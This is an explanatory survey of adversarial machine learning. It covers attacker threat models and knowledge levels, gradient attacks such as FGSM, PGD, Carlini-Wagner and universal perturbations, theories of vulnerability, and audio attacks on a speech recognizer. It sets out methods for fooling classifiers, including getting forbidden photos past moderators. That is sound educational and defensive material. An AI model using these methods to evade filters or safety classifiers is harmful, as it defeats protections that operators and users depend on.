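# Adversarial attacks on AI systems: what access and knowledge an attacker needs

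## What must an attacker have before it can attack an AI system?

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. For example, a spammer pads an advertisement with harmless words so that a filter delivers it, or someone retouches a forbidden photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an automatic moderator lets it through. In both cases the software runs as its developers wrote it and still gives the wrong answer, without anyone breaking into a computer. The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the field's output at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

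Some attacks on an AI system require a full copy of it, others require thousands of its answers, and a few require only guesses about how systems of that kind usually behave.

### Models, losses and gradients

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input x, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns an output f(x), such as the label "cat". It computes the output with a fixed sequence of arithmetic, called the architecture, which contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, developers collect training data, usually inputs paired with the right answers, and run a program that gradually adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data.

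Spam filters from twenty years ago are about the smallest models that illustrate all this. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two of them, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate. Each filter consists of a threshold and a list of parameters, called weights, one for each of almost 290,000 words and other features. Weights are positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the features in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds the threshold.

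The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each part of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, changed slightly while the parameters stayed fixed. In the spam filter, adding a word changes the score by that word's weight, so the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A spammer who has this list appends the words with the most negative weights to lower the score. In a large neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, but anyone who has the parameters can compute it with the same software that trained the network.

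### The attacker's problem

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), state the problem for image classifiers. Take an input x whose true label is c(x), and which the model classifies correctly. Find a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong answer will do. In the targeted version, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer ŷ, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = ŷ. The altered input x + δ is the adversarial example. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the bars with the small p denote a way of measuring the size of a change. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. With this measure and ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change any number of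 pixels, but none by more than 8.

A targeted attack, which must cause a specific wrong output, is harder than an untargeted attack, which can cause any wrong output. The two are the same for a moderator that can only answer "allow" or "block", because each input has only one wrong answer.

*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of the loss. The attacker chooses the δ within the budget that makes the loss on the true answer as large as possible. This reverses training, because the attacker adjusts the example to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed, whereas the developer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples. Both would like the gradient, because it gives the direction in which to adjust.

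The budget represents limits on what an attacker can change without defeating the attack's purpose, and it applies to more than pixels. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses a penalty for each alteration instead of a fixed limit. The spammer starts from the message that would sell best and looks for the variant with the lowest penalty that the filter lets through. Deleting the product's name carries a higher penalty than deleting most other words.

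### What the spam filters showed about knowledge

These formulas don't specify what the attacker knows about f, and the first studies simply made an assumption about it. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues assumed that a spammer had complete information. The spammer knew the filter, its probabilities for every word, and the costs its owner assigned to each kind of mistake. When allowed to add up to 20 words per message, the spammer got all 481 spam messages in one test collection past a standard filter, which had missed 94 before the attack. The paper listed incomplete information as future work.

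In 2005, Lowd and Meek called the assumption that an attacker has perfect knowledge unrealistic, and they measured the effect of varying what the attacker knows. In their good-word study, they counted how many words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam delivered. The spammer could send test messages, called queries, and see whether the filter blocked them. Without queries, the spammer needed 112 words against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter. After about 3,000 to 4,000 queries, the counts fell to 59 and 20 respectively, and after 60,000 or more, they fell to 29 and 9.

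The spammer with no queries relied on data instead. It compared word frequencies in public text, such as Reuters articles and Usenet posts, with those in a public archive of spam, and picked the words that were most frequent in the ordinary text relative to the spam. The data had to suit the filter. The Reuters list that needed 112 words against one filter needed 735 against the other, and random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek also remark that a spammer with the exact training data and settings of the naive Bayes filter could reconstruct its exact weights, because training such a filter is little more than counting. This is unlikely to work for a large neural network, whose training involves random choices and enormous computing power.

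These simulations used mail from 2004 and thresholds so strict that the filters blocked a tenth of legitimate messages, so the word counts are a poor guide to today's filters. The more useful finding is the trade-off that an attacker who knows less can still succeed but has to change the input more.

### Five conditions, and a standard vocabulary for them

The phrase "access to the system" can cover at least five things.

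An attacker may have an input channel, a route through which data they influence reaches the model, such as an upload form, a microphone, or a road sign that a car's camera will pass. The attacker may know all or part of the model, and may know the training data or have similar data. They may also be able to see the model's answers, or to change the training data before the model is trained, which is called data poisoning.

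An attacker can have some of these without the others. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can influence what a vision system receives but can't see its outputs. Someone who has downloaded every parameter of a hospital's image classifier has full knowledge of the model, but can't attack the hospital's system without a way to get an image into it. Any useful claim about danger therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what it can access, what it knows and what it can observe.

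Vassilev and colleagues offer the nearest thing to an official vocabulary, and sensibly they keep what an attacker can do separate from what it knows. For models that classify or predict, they list six capabilities:

- training data control: inserting or altering some of the training examples;
- model control: changing the parameters, for instance to plant a hidden trigger;
- testing data control: altering the inputs that the finished model receives, which is how an attacker delivers an adversarial example;
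- label limit: strictly a restriction, which applies when the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose the labels on them;
- source code control: modifying the learning program or the libraries it relies on, many of which are open source;
- query access: submitting inputs and receiving predictions, with or without confidence scores.

Most attacks need only one or two of these six items. Vassilev and colleagues describe only one class, backdoor attacks, as requiring control over both training and testing data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears. The scheme applies to any modality (kind of data), so it covers attacks on both voice assistants and malware scanners.

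Attacks are customarily classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

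Researchers do not use the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box consistently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge, so it classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as gray-box. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, requires only the architecture and parameters, so there the same attacker is white-box. The survey's definition fits adversarial examples better, because computing a gradient requires the parameters but no training data. Liu and colleagues note that much of the work labeled black-box assumes that the attacker knows the architecture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* defines a black-box attacker as one who sees inputs and their outputs, which leaves no term for an attacker who sees no outputs.

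### A finer grid

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each attacker has at the start, using four dimensions.

One is whether the attacker may query the target before sending the final input. Another is how much detail the answers contain: the label alone, confidence scores for the few likeliest labels ("top-k"), or scores for every label. The remaining two concern the attacker's own data. Its quality is the degree to which it overlaps with the distribution of data behind the target, from no overlap through partial to complete. Its quantity is either enough to train a useful model or too little. An attacker who sends no queries gets no answers, so the combinations come to 24 cells:

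| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or none | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| No overlap, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Partial overlap, little | studied | none | none | one attack |
| Partial overlap, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Complete overlap, little | studied | studied | none | studied |
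| Complete overlap, plenty | studied | studied | none | studied |

Half of the cells are empty, though most of them seem to describe realistic attacks. Eight of the twelve are for attackers who have plenty of data that only partly matches the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, which seems right, because anyone can collect many pictures from the web but hardly anyone can draw samples from a company's private training set. Of the other four, one is in the label-only column and three are in the top-k column, although commercial services commonly give top-k answers. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, draws on tens of thousands of labels, and there is no reason for it to return a score for each.

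A system can be vulnerable even if its cell is empty. To test the top-k column, Suya and colleagues adapted a good attack from the all-scores column and ran it in the targeted setting with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top score visible. It clearly beat the one existing top-k attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses the label and ignores the score. An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so the extra information cannot put them at a disadvantage. The result more likely means that researchers have not yet found good methods for that column. The survey stops in 2023 and covers only images, so some cells may have been filled since.

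The grid is still coarse about the number of queries, since it puts an attacker with ten queries in the same column as one with ten million. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of attackers who collude at different stages of a model's production, uses four levels: no access, one query, a limited number k, and no limit. Its example of the one-query level is malware that must get past the classifier on a victim's machine. The no-limit level fits an attacker who runs the model on its own hardware. Between those two levels, the number of queries worth making depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the resulting word list gets ten million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects a thousand accounts.

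Public models complicate the data dimensions because an attacker with no data can still download a model that someone else trained on a lot of it. Suya and colleagues treat this as a sub-axis. They record such an attacker's own data as zero and set its quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. They add that such models are plentiful for images but may not exist in other fields, especially security-focused ones.

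### Hidden parameters, visible gradients

Neither the colors nor the grid covers services that return an explanation with a decision, such as a heat map of the regions that mattered or the nearest input that would have received a different decision. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use such explanations, and they argue that what an attacker knows about the model is separate from what the interface discloses. A company can keep every parameter secret and still reveal gradients, because a raw saliency map, a common type of explanation, is the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

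In a model like the spam filter, the score is w · x − T, where w is the list of weights and T is the threshold. The gradient of the score is w, so a single answer explained by its gradient reveals every weight. With only yes-or-no answers and a dictionary of 23,000 words, Lowd and Meek needed a median of 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other to find close to the smallest change that would disguise a message. They were looking for a disguise rather than the weights, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to be due to that difference alone.

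An attacker learns less from each answer a neural network gives. Oksuz and colleagues review an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which an attacker trained a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. For larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold, at a lower target accuracy. Another attack they describe still needed 2.5 million queries to match an older method's result, down from 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues say that not every service with gradient explanations can be exploited with few queries. Explanations that smooth or average the gradient sometimes preserve much less of what the attacker wants.

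They study the theft of models and private data, not ordinary adversarial examples, but the same explanations could also help an attacker craft those examples. A raw input gradient is what an attacker with white-box access would compute. A stolen copy of the model can serve as a surrogate model, a stand-in on which to prepare the attack. An explanation that shows the nearest input with a different outcome is uncomfortably close to an adversarial example supplied by the service itself. Switching the explanations off helps only partly, since attackers can build approximate explanations from the predictions.

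### Four people and one photo service

Suppose a company checks photographs for a social network and blocks the forbidden ones. Four people each want one forbidden photograph to pass.

The first is an engineer at the company who can read the parameters, the code and the training data, which is white-box access under any definition. If the engineer has copied only the parameters, Vassilev and colleagues would call the access gray-box, but the engineer can compute gradients either way. Suya and colleagues' grid doesn't include this person because it covers only black-box attacks. An engineer who can also edit the training data or the code has further capabilities and would have little reason to use an adversarial example.

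The second is a paying customer who submits photographs through the company's interface and reads the replies. This customer belongs in the label-only column if the service replies "allow" or "block", and in the all-scores column if it lists a confidence for each of half a dozen forbidden categories. The row depends on what else the customer has. With nothing else, it is the top row, which many papers cover. A customer who also has a hundred thousand photographs from the web, which are easy to collect, belongs in one of the rows where the survey found no attack in any column, but can still ignore those photographs and use a method from the top row. If the service also returns a heat map of the offending region, the customer has extra information that the grid does not record.

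The third attacker has never sent the service anything but knows that the company built it on a public model, so this person downloads that model and prepares the photograph at home. NIST's definitions class this as gray-box knowledge, because the attacker knows the architecture and perhaps many of the parameters, depending on how much the company retrained. In the grid, this attacker belongs in the no-queries column and has no data beyond what comes with the public model. That data probably overlaps only partially with the company's training data, since the company must have added its own examples of forbidden pictures. Suya and colleagues found four attacks in that cell. Most work on attacks without queries assumes complete overlap, which this attacker probably lacks. Whether the photograph will also fool the company's version depends on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model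 against another.

The fourth person can post one image and sees nothing afterwards, not even whether it stayed up. This person has only an input channel and so belongs in the top left cell, where the survey found a single attack that works without a downloaded model. That attack manipulates the frequencies that make up the image. A more resourceful person in the same position would download an unrelated image classifier and use it to prepare the image, as about a dozen published attacks do.

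Vassilev and colleagues' definition of a black-box attacker permits query access but doesn't require it, so it covers both the customer and the person with one blind post. The customer may be able to try 100,000 variants and see how the score changes each time, while the other person gets a single attempt. A paper that reports a 90% attack success rate "in the black-box setting" could be describing either attacker, and the photo company can't make much use of the figure until it knows which.

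The four attackers can also gain knowledge and access over time. The customer may find out which public model the system is built on, and then use that model to reduce the number of queries needed. Or the customer may use queries to train a copy of the system's model, and then compute the copy's gradients without querying the system again. Liu and colleagues left this kind of copying, called model stealing, out of their study of combined attacks because it turns a black-box attacker into something close to a white-box one.

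## What can an attacker do with full access to the model?

The engineer who copied the photo service's parameters can run the model at home as often as they like and compute the gradient for the forbidden photograph. Someone without the parameters would have to estimate it by changing one number at a time and watching the score, and even a small color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the effect of every number in a single pass backward through the network.

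With the gradient in hand, the attacker faces an ordinary optimization problem:

maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and y is the true label. For a deep network no formula gives the exact answer, because the loss rises and falls in complicated ways as the pixels change. Attackers approximate it by starting from the original input and moving in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To get one particular wrong answer, they put that answer in place of y and move so that the loss falls.

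### Where gradient attacks came from

The good-word attacks on spam filters needed only a list of weights and, like other early evasion methods, worked only on linear classifiers or similarly simple ones. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017), described an attack that works on any classifier whose score has a gradient. The attack changes the input in small steps that lower the classifier's "malicious" score. Whenever the total change exceeds the budget, it moves the input back to the edge of what the budget allows.

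One test of the attack targeted detectors of malicious PDF files that count how often each of about 100 keywords appears. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker was allowed only to raise the counts. A linear detector almost always missed a malicious file after five to ten additions. The attack usually kept adding the same keyword, /Linearized, which the detector treated as the strongest sign that a file was harmless.

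Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made a deep image network misclassify it. They searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine that takes a lot of computation to run on many images. Random changes of similar size had almost no effect. On handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, a directed change of about 0.065 per pixel made one network misclassify every digit, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Even with noise of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, the network still classified half of them correctly.

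*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a method that needs only one gradient and offered an explanation of why such a crude method works.

### The fast gradient sign method

The method is one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each number in it with +1 or −1. The attacker feeds the image to the model, computes the gradient, keeps only the signs, and makes every pixel brighter or darker by ε.

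The attack can ignore the sizes of the gradients because the budget limits the change to each pixel separately. Close to x, the loss is approximately L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g₁ is the gradient at the first pixel and δ₁ is the change to it. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the best choice for each is the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, even where the gradient is tiny. If the budget limited the total Euclidean length of the change instead, a larger change to one pixel would leave less for the others, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

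Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on images of digits and made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people still read the digits easily. Much smaller changes work on photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* shows a picture of a robin that a standard network, VGG-19, recognizes with 98% confidence. The network mislabels the picture after the method changes each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 255.

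### What knowing the signs is worth

The approximation above is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose such a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by 0.01, and the example's score is 0.5 above the decision threshold.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights lowers each input with a positive weight and raises each input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0. This puts the example 0.5 below the threshold and flips the decision.

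An attacker who picks the signs at random also moves the score by 0.0001 per input, but some changes raise it and others lower it, so most of them cancel. A sum of n terms of equal size with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Flipping the decision would take a shift fifty times as large, which in practice never happens.

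Both attackers changed every input by 0.01, but the one who knew the signs shifted the score 100 times as far. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, and it comes entirely from knowing the signs. Partial knowledge also helps. An attacker who gets a share p of the signs right shifts the score by (2p − 1) × 1.0 on average, so getting 76% right is enough to flip this decision. With 55% right, the shift is only 0.1, and the attacker would have to change each input by a little over five times as much. Similarly, spammers who knew less about the filter had to add more words.

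The advantage grows with the number of inputs. In the table, the budget stays at 0.01, and the weights shrink as inputs are added so that scores on ordinary data stay on roughly the same scale.

| Inputs | Size of each weight | Shift with every sign known | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

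An attacker with perfect knowledge of the model can't move the example across a margin of 0.5 if it has 100 inputs, but can move it twenty times that far if it has a million. This is the basic reason systems that read images or recordings are so exposed, although a classifier with more inputs may also be more certain of its answers, which would offset some of the effect. Real data behave in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in images of 784 pixels. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones, again with ε = 0.25.

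### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. After a full step of ε the slopes may be different, and part of the step may have been in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

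xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where t counts the steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the nearest point within the budget.

When the budget limits each pixel separately, projection means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. For example, a pixel with brightness 100 and a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. With steps of 2 and a gradient that is always positive, it reaches 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels make the gradient negative along the way, the next step lowers the pixel's brightness instead. The fast method cannot make that correction. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget, and they may run the procedure several times and keep the result with the highest loss.

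Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps strengthen an attack on a network that they had trained to resist attacks. Without an attack, the network classified 87.3% of small photographs correctly. With ε = 8, the fast gradient sign method reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of projected gradient descent to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. An evaluator who used only the fast method would have missed about a quarter of the failures found with twenty steps.

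Mądry and colleagues also started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. From this they conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better. They concede that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss that none of their runs found.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

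Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and makes the loss as high as it can, even if a smaller change would have been enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the wrong answer instead and look for the smallest change that produces it:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), where x + δ must be a valid image.

The first term is the size of the change. The second measures how far the attack is from success, and c sets how much that counts. In this formula f is not the model, as it was earlier, but

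f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ ),

where t is the label that the attacker wants and the Z values are the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 7 and the attacker wants "dog", which stands at 4. Then f is 3, and it falls to 0 when "dog" catches up. With κ = 0 there is no reward for going further. With κ = 5 the attack continues to gain until "dog" leads by 5, which makes the mistake more confident and the change larger.

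If c is too small, the optimizer keeps the change to the image small but never reaches the wrong label. If c is too large, it reaches the label but changes the image more than necessary. On images of digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values per image and running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They keep every pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and optimizing w.

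Szegedy and colleagues had already balanced the size of the change against the attack's success, but they measured success with the ordinary training loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven measures of success and found that the ordinary loss was the worst, while the best gave changes about a third as large. The ordinary loss has a tiny gradient while the network is confident of the right answer and a very large one once the image starts to change, so no single value of c, the weight given to success, suits the whole search.

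They also tested the attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. When the goal was a randomly chosen wrong label, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of images, an iterated version on 99%, and their own attack on all of them. They could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so computing power is hardly an obstacle for someone who has the model's parameters.

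### One change for many inputs

All of these attacks compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single change that works on most images.

The algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of images one at a time. It skips any image whose label already changes when v is added. For each of the others, it computes the smallest further change that would change the label, adds that to v, and projects v back within the size limit. It repeats this process over the whole set until v changes the labels of enough images. With 10,000 images and each pixel's change limited to 10 out of 255, the resulting patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. With only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, the pattern for one network still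 changed the labels of more than 30% of them.

The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, since most images end up with one of a few dominant labels, but the attacker needs access to the model only once. The engineer at the photo company could compute a pattern in an afternoon and give it to people who have never seen the model, and they would only have to add it to their pictures.

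A single pattern like this can change the labels of many images only if the boundaries around those images run in related directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the nearest boundary for each of many images and found that most of these directions lie close to a small common set. A random change of Euclidean length 2,000 altered the labels of 10% of images. A random change of the same length built only from the 100 leading common directions altered 38%, and the computed pattern altered 85%.

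The square-root gap also appears with real photographs. According to the paper, a random change needs a length of about 20,000 to alter the label of a typical image, about √n times the length of the smallest change tailored to that image. Each image has n = 150,000 numbers, so the tailored change has a length of around 50.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. Developers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, and a nearly linear function of many inputs has the weakness in the worked example. Szegedy and colleagues had instead pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of possible images, too small for random sampling to hit, and others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. As evidence for their view, Goodfellow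 and colleagues could point out that their one-step method worked and that plain linear classifiers failed too. They also found that when they moved an image steadily along the direction of the gradient's signs, the wrong answers filled a broad stretch of the line.

The linear explanation is at best approximately true. A modern network is typically piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line between the two and found that it crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did. The network can still be nearly linear along such a line if its slope changes only slightly from region to region, and Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the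 wrong label rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial version. Approximate linearity is also consistent with their results on Inception v3, where one step along the signs of the gradient produced some wrong answer for every image, but almost never the one they had chosen.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights respond to patterns people can't see because those patterns are real and help the network to classify. They define a feature as any function h that turns an input x into a number, and use labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · h(x) is clearly positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns useful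 features whether or not they are robust.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each training photograph was given a random new label and changed slightly so that an ordinary network would classify it under that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat" but still look like a dog. To a person, nearly all of the resulting training set looks mislabeled, yet a new network trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labeled photographs well. In training, the small changes were almost the only thing that connected the pictures to their labels, so the changes that produced the label "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. A companion experiment removed the features that a robust network doesn't use, and ordinary training on what remained produced a network with considerable resistance to attack.

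This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns in the data, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, constructed by Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks already trained on labeled data.

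A more recent proposal is that attackers can exploit how networks represent features internally. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by assigning each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When one feature becomes active, it slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference is normally small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, with signs chosen so that all the interference adds up on one target. This is the same sum as in the worked example, with features in place of pixels.

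Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used tiny networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer in the data increased the overlap, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap, so in these networks overlap and vulnerability affect each other. The researchers could not change the overlap in ResNet18, a real image network, so they compared versions with more and less resistance to attack. An indirect measure suggested less overlap in the more resistant versions. In the network's last stage, attacks by projected gradient descent also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. The theory predicts this, but the result is also consistent with other theories.

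Superposition can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because the linear classifier of 3s and 7s has no hidden units in which features could overlap and still fails on 99% of altered digits. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes from theory and controlled experiments that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a formula for exploiting overlap does not by itself show that overlap is the cause. The three accounts are compatible, and the relabeling experiment is the most direct evidence for any of them on real image data. An attacker with the parameters doesn't need to know the cause, but it matters to one without them, because patterns that come from the data are likely to turn up in other networks trained on similar data.

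### Where gradients fail

Full access lets the attacker compute any gradient that exists, but the gradient may be useless. When Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDFs in 2013, the neural networks' score was almost flat around most malicious files. The attack stopped after a few steps, which made the networks seem much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulls the file toward known harmless ones, which gave the attack a direction to follow across the flat region.

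A defense can make a model look robust when it is still vulnerable. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, made a network's logits roughly 100 times larger than usual. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to zero, and the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids the rounding by taking its gradient from the logits, and it succeeded on every image.

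Other systems contain steps that have no useful gradient. If a service rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying, a slight change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can apply the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that developers already use this trick to train networks with coarsely rounded parameters. Some defenses instead insert random steps so that each gradient the attacker computes is a poor estimate, as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes. The attacker can average many of these estimates to get a better one.

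Decision trees have no gradient because they consist of yes-or-no tests. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, describes attackers who train a smooth surrogate model to imitate the tree, attack the surrogate, and then use the result on the tree. Text raises a related difficulty because an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, such as 0.01.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack is hard to interpret. There may be no such example, or the gradient may have been flat, the steps too few or the objective badly chosen. Mądry and colleagues say that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. The alternative is to prove mathematically that no change within the budget alters the answer, which Carlini and Wagner describe as much harder. They wrote that, as of 2016, every attempt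 at such a proof had relied on approximations.

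## Which kinds of input can be attacked, and how are they reached?

Images are unusually well suited to attack because an attacker can slightly change many pixels and leave a photograph looking the same. Most other inputs allow less freedom, but Vassilev and colleagues list published attacks on text, audio, video, malware, network traffic and tabular records as well as images. Attackers can therefore target any of these modalities, but only in the loose sense that someone has fooled some model of each kind. Success rates and the access required vary widely, largely because attackers have to leave different things intact in different kinds of input.

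| Input | What the attacker can change | What has to stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Pixels, or objects in front of the camera | What a person sees |
| Speech and other sound | The recorded waveform, or sounds in the room | What a person hears |
| Text | Characters, words, added passages | The meaning, if a person will read it |
| Lidar and radar | Objects in the scene, or false pulses sent to the sensor | The physics of the sensor |
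| Malware | Added or rewritten code and data | The harmful behavior |
| Network traffic | Size, timing and content of the attacker's own packets | The protocol and the purpose of the traffic |
| Tabular records | Fields that the attacker reports or influences | Agreement with other fields and outside checks |
| Game moves | The attacker's own moves | The rules |

Attacks on video resemble attacks on images, but the attacker doesn't have to change every frame. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker has full access and changes only a few frames of a clip.

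### Sound

A digital recording is also a long list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for speech, so an attacker can use gradients to alter it directly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, with full knowledge of its parameters. They picked ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings, and in every case they found an altered recording that DeepSpeech transcribed as exactly the chosen sentence. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original, about the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

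The attack on the speech recognizer DeepSpeech had to be targeted, because an untargeted one might only produce a misspelling. Producing a chosen sentence is harder than producing a chosen label. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives each frame a probability for every character. A second step merges repeated characters and removes blanks, so the frames "a a b – – b" become "abb". Many frame sequences produce the same sentence, and the training loss is based on their combined probability. An attacker can change the audio to lower this loss for the sentence they want.

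However, lowering that loss wastes effort on characters that are already correct. If the attacker wants "ABCD" and the network already transcribes the audio as "ABCX", it also raises the probabilities of A, B and C. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried a second loss that ignores a character once it is the most likely one, as their attack on images had done for labels. This made the added sound 7 decibels quieter, but the result was reliable only when DeepSpeech used the simpler of its two methods for choosing the final text.

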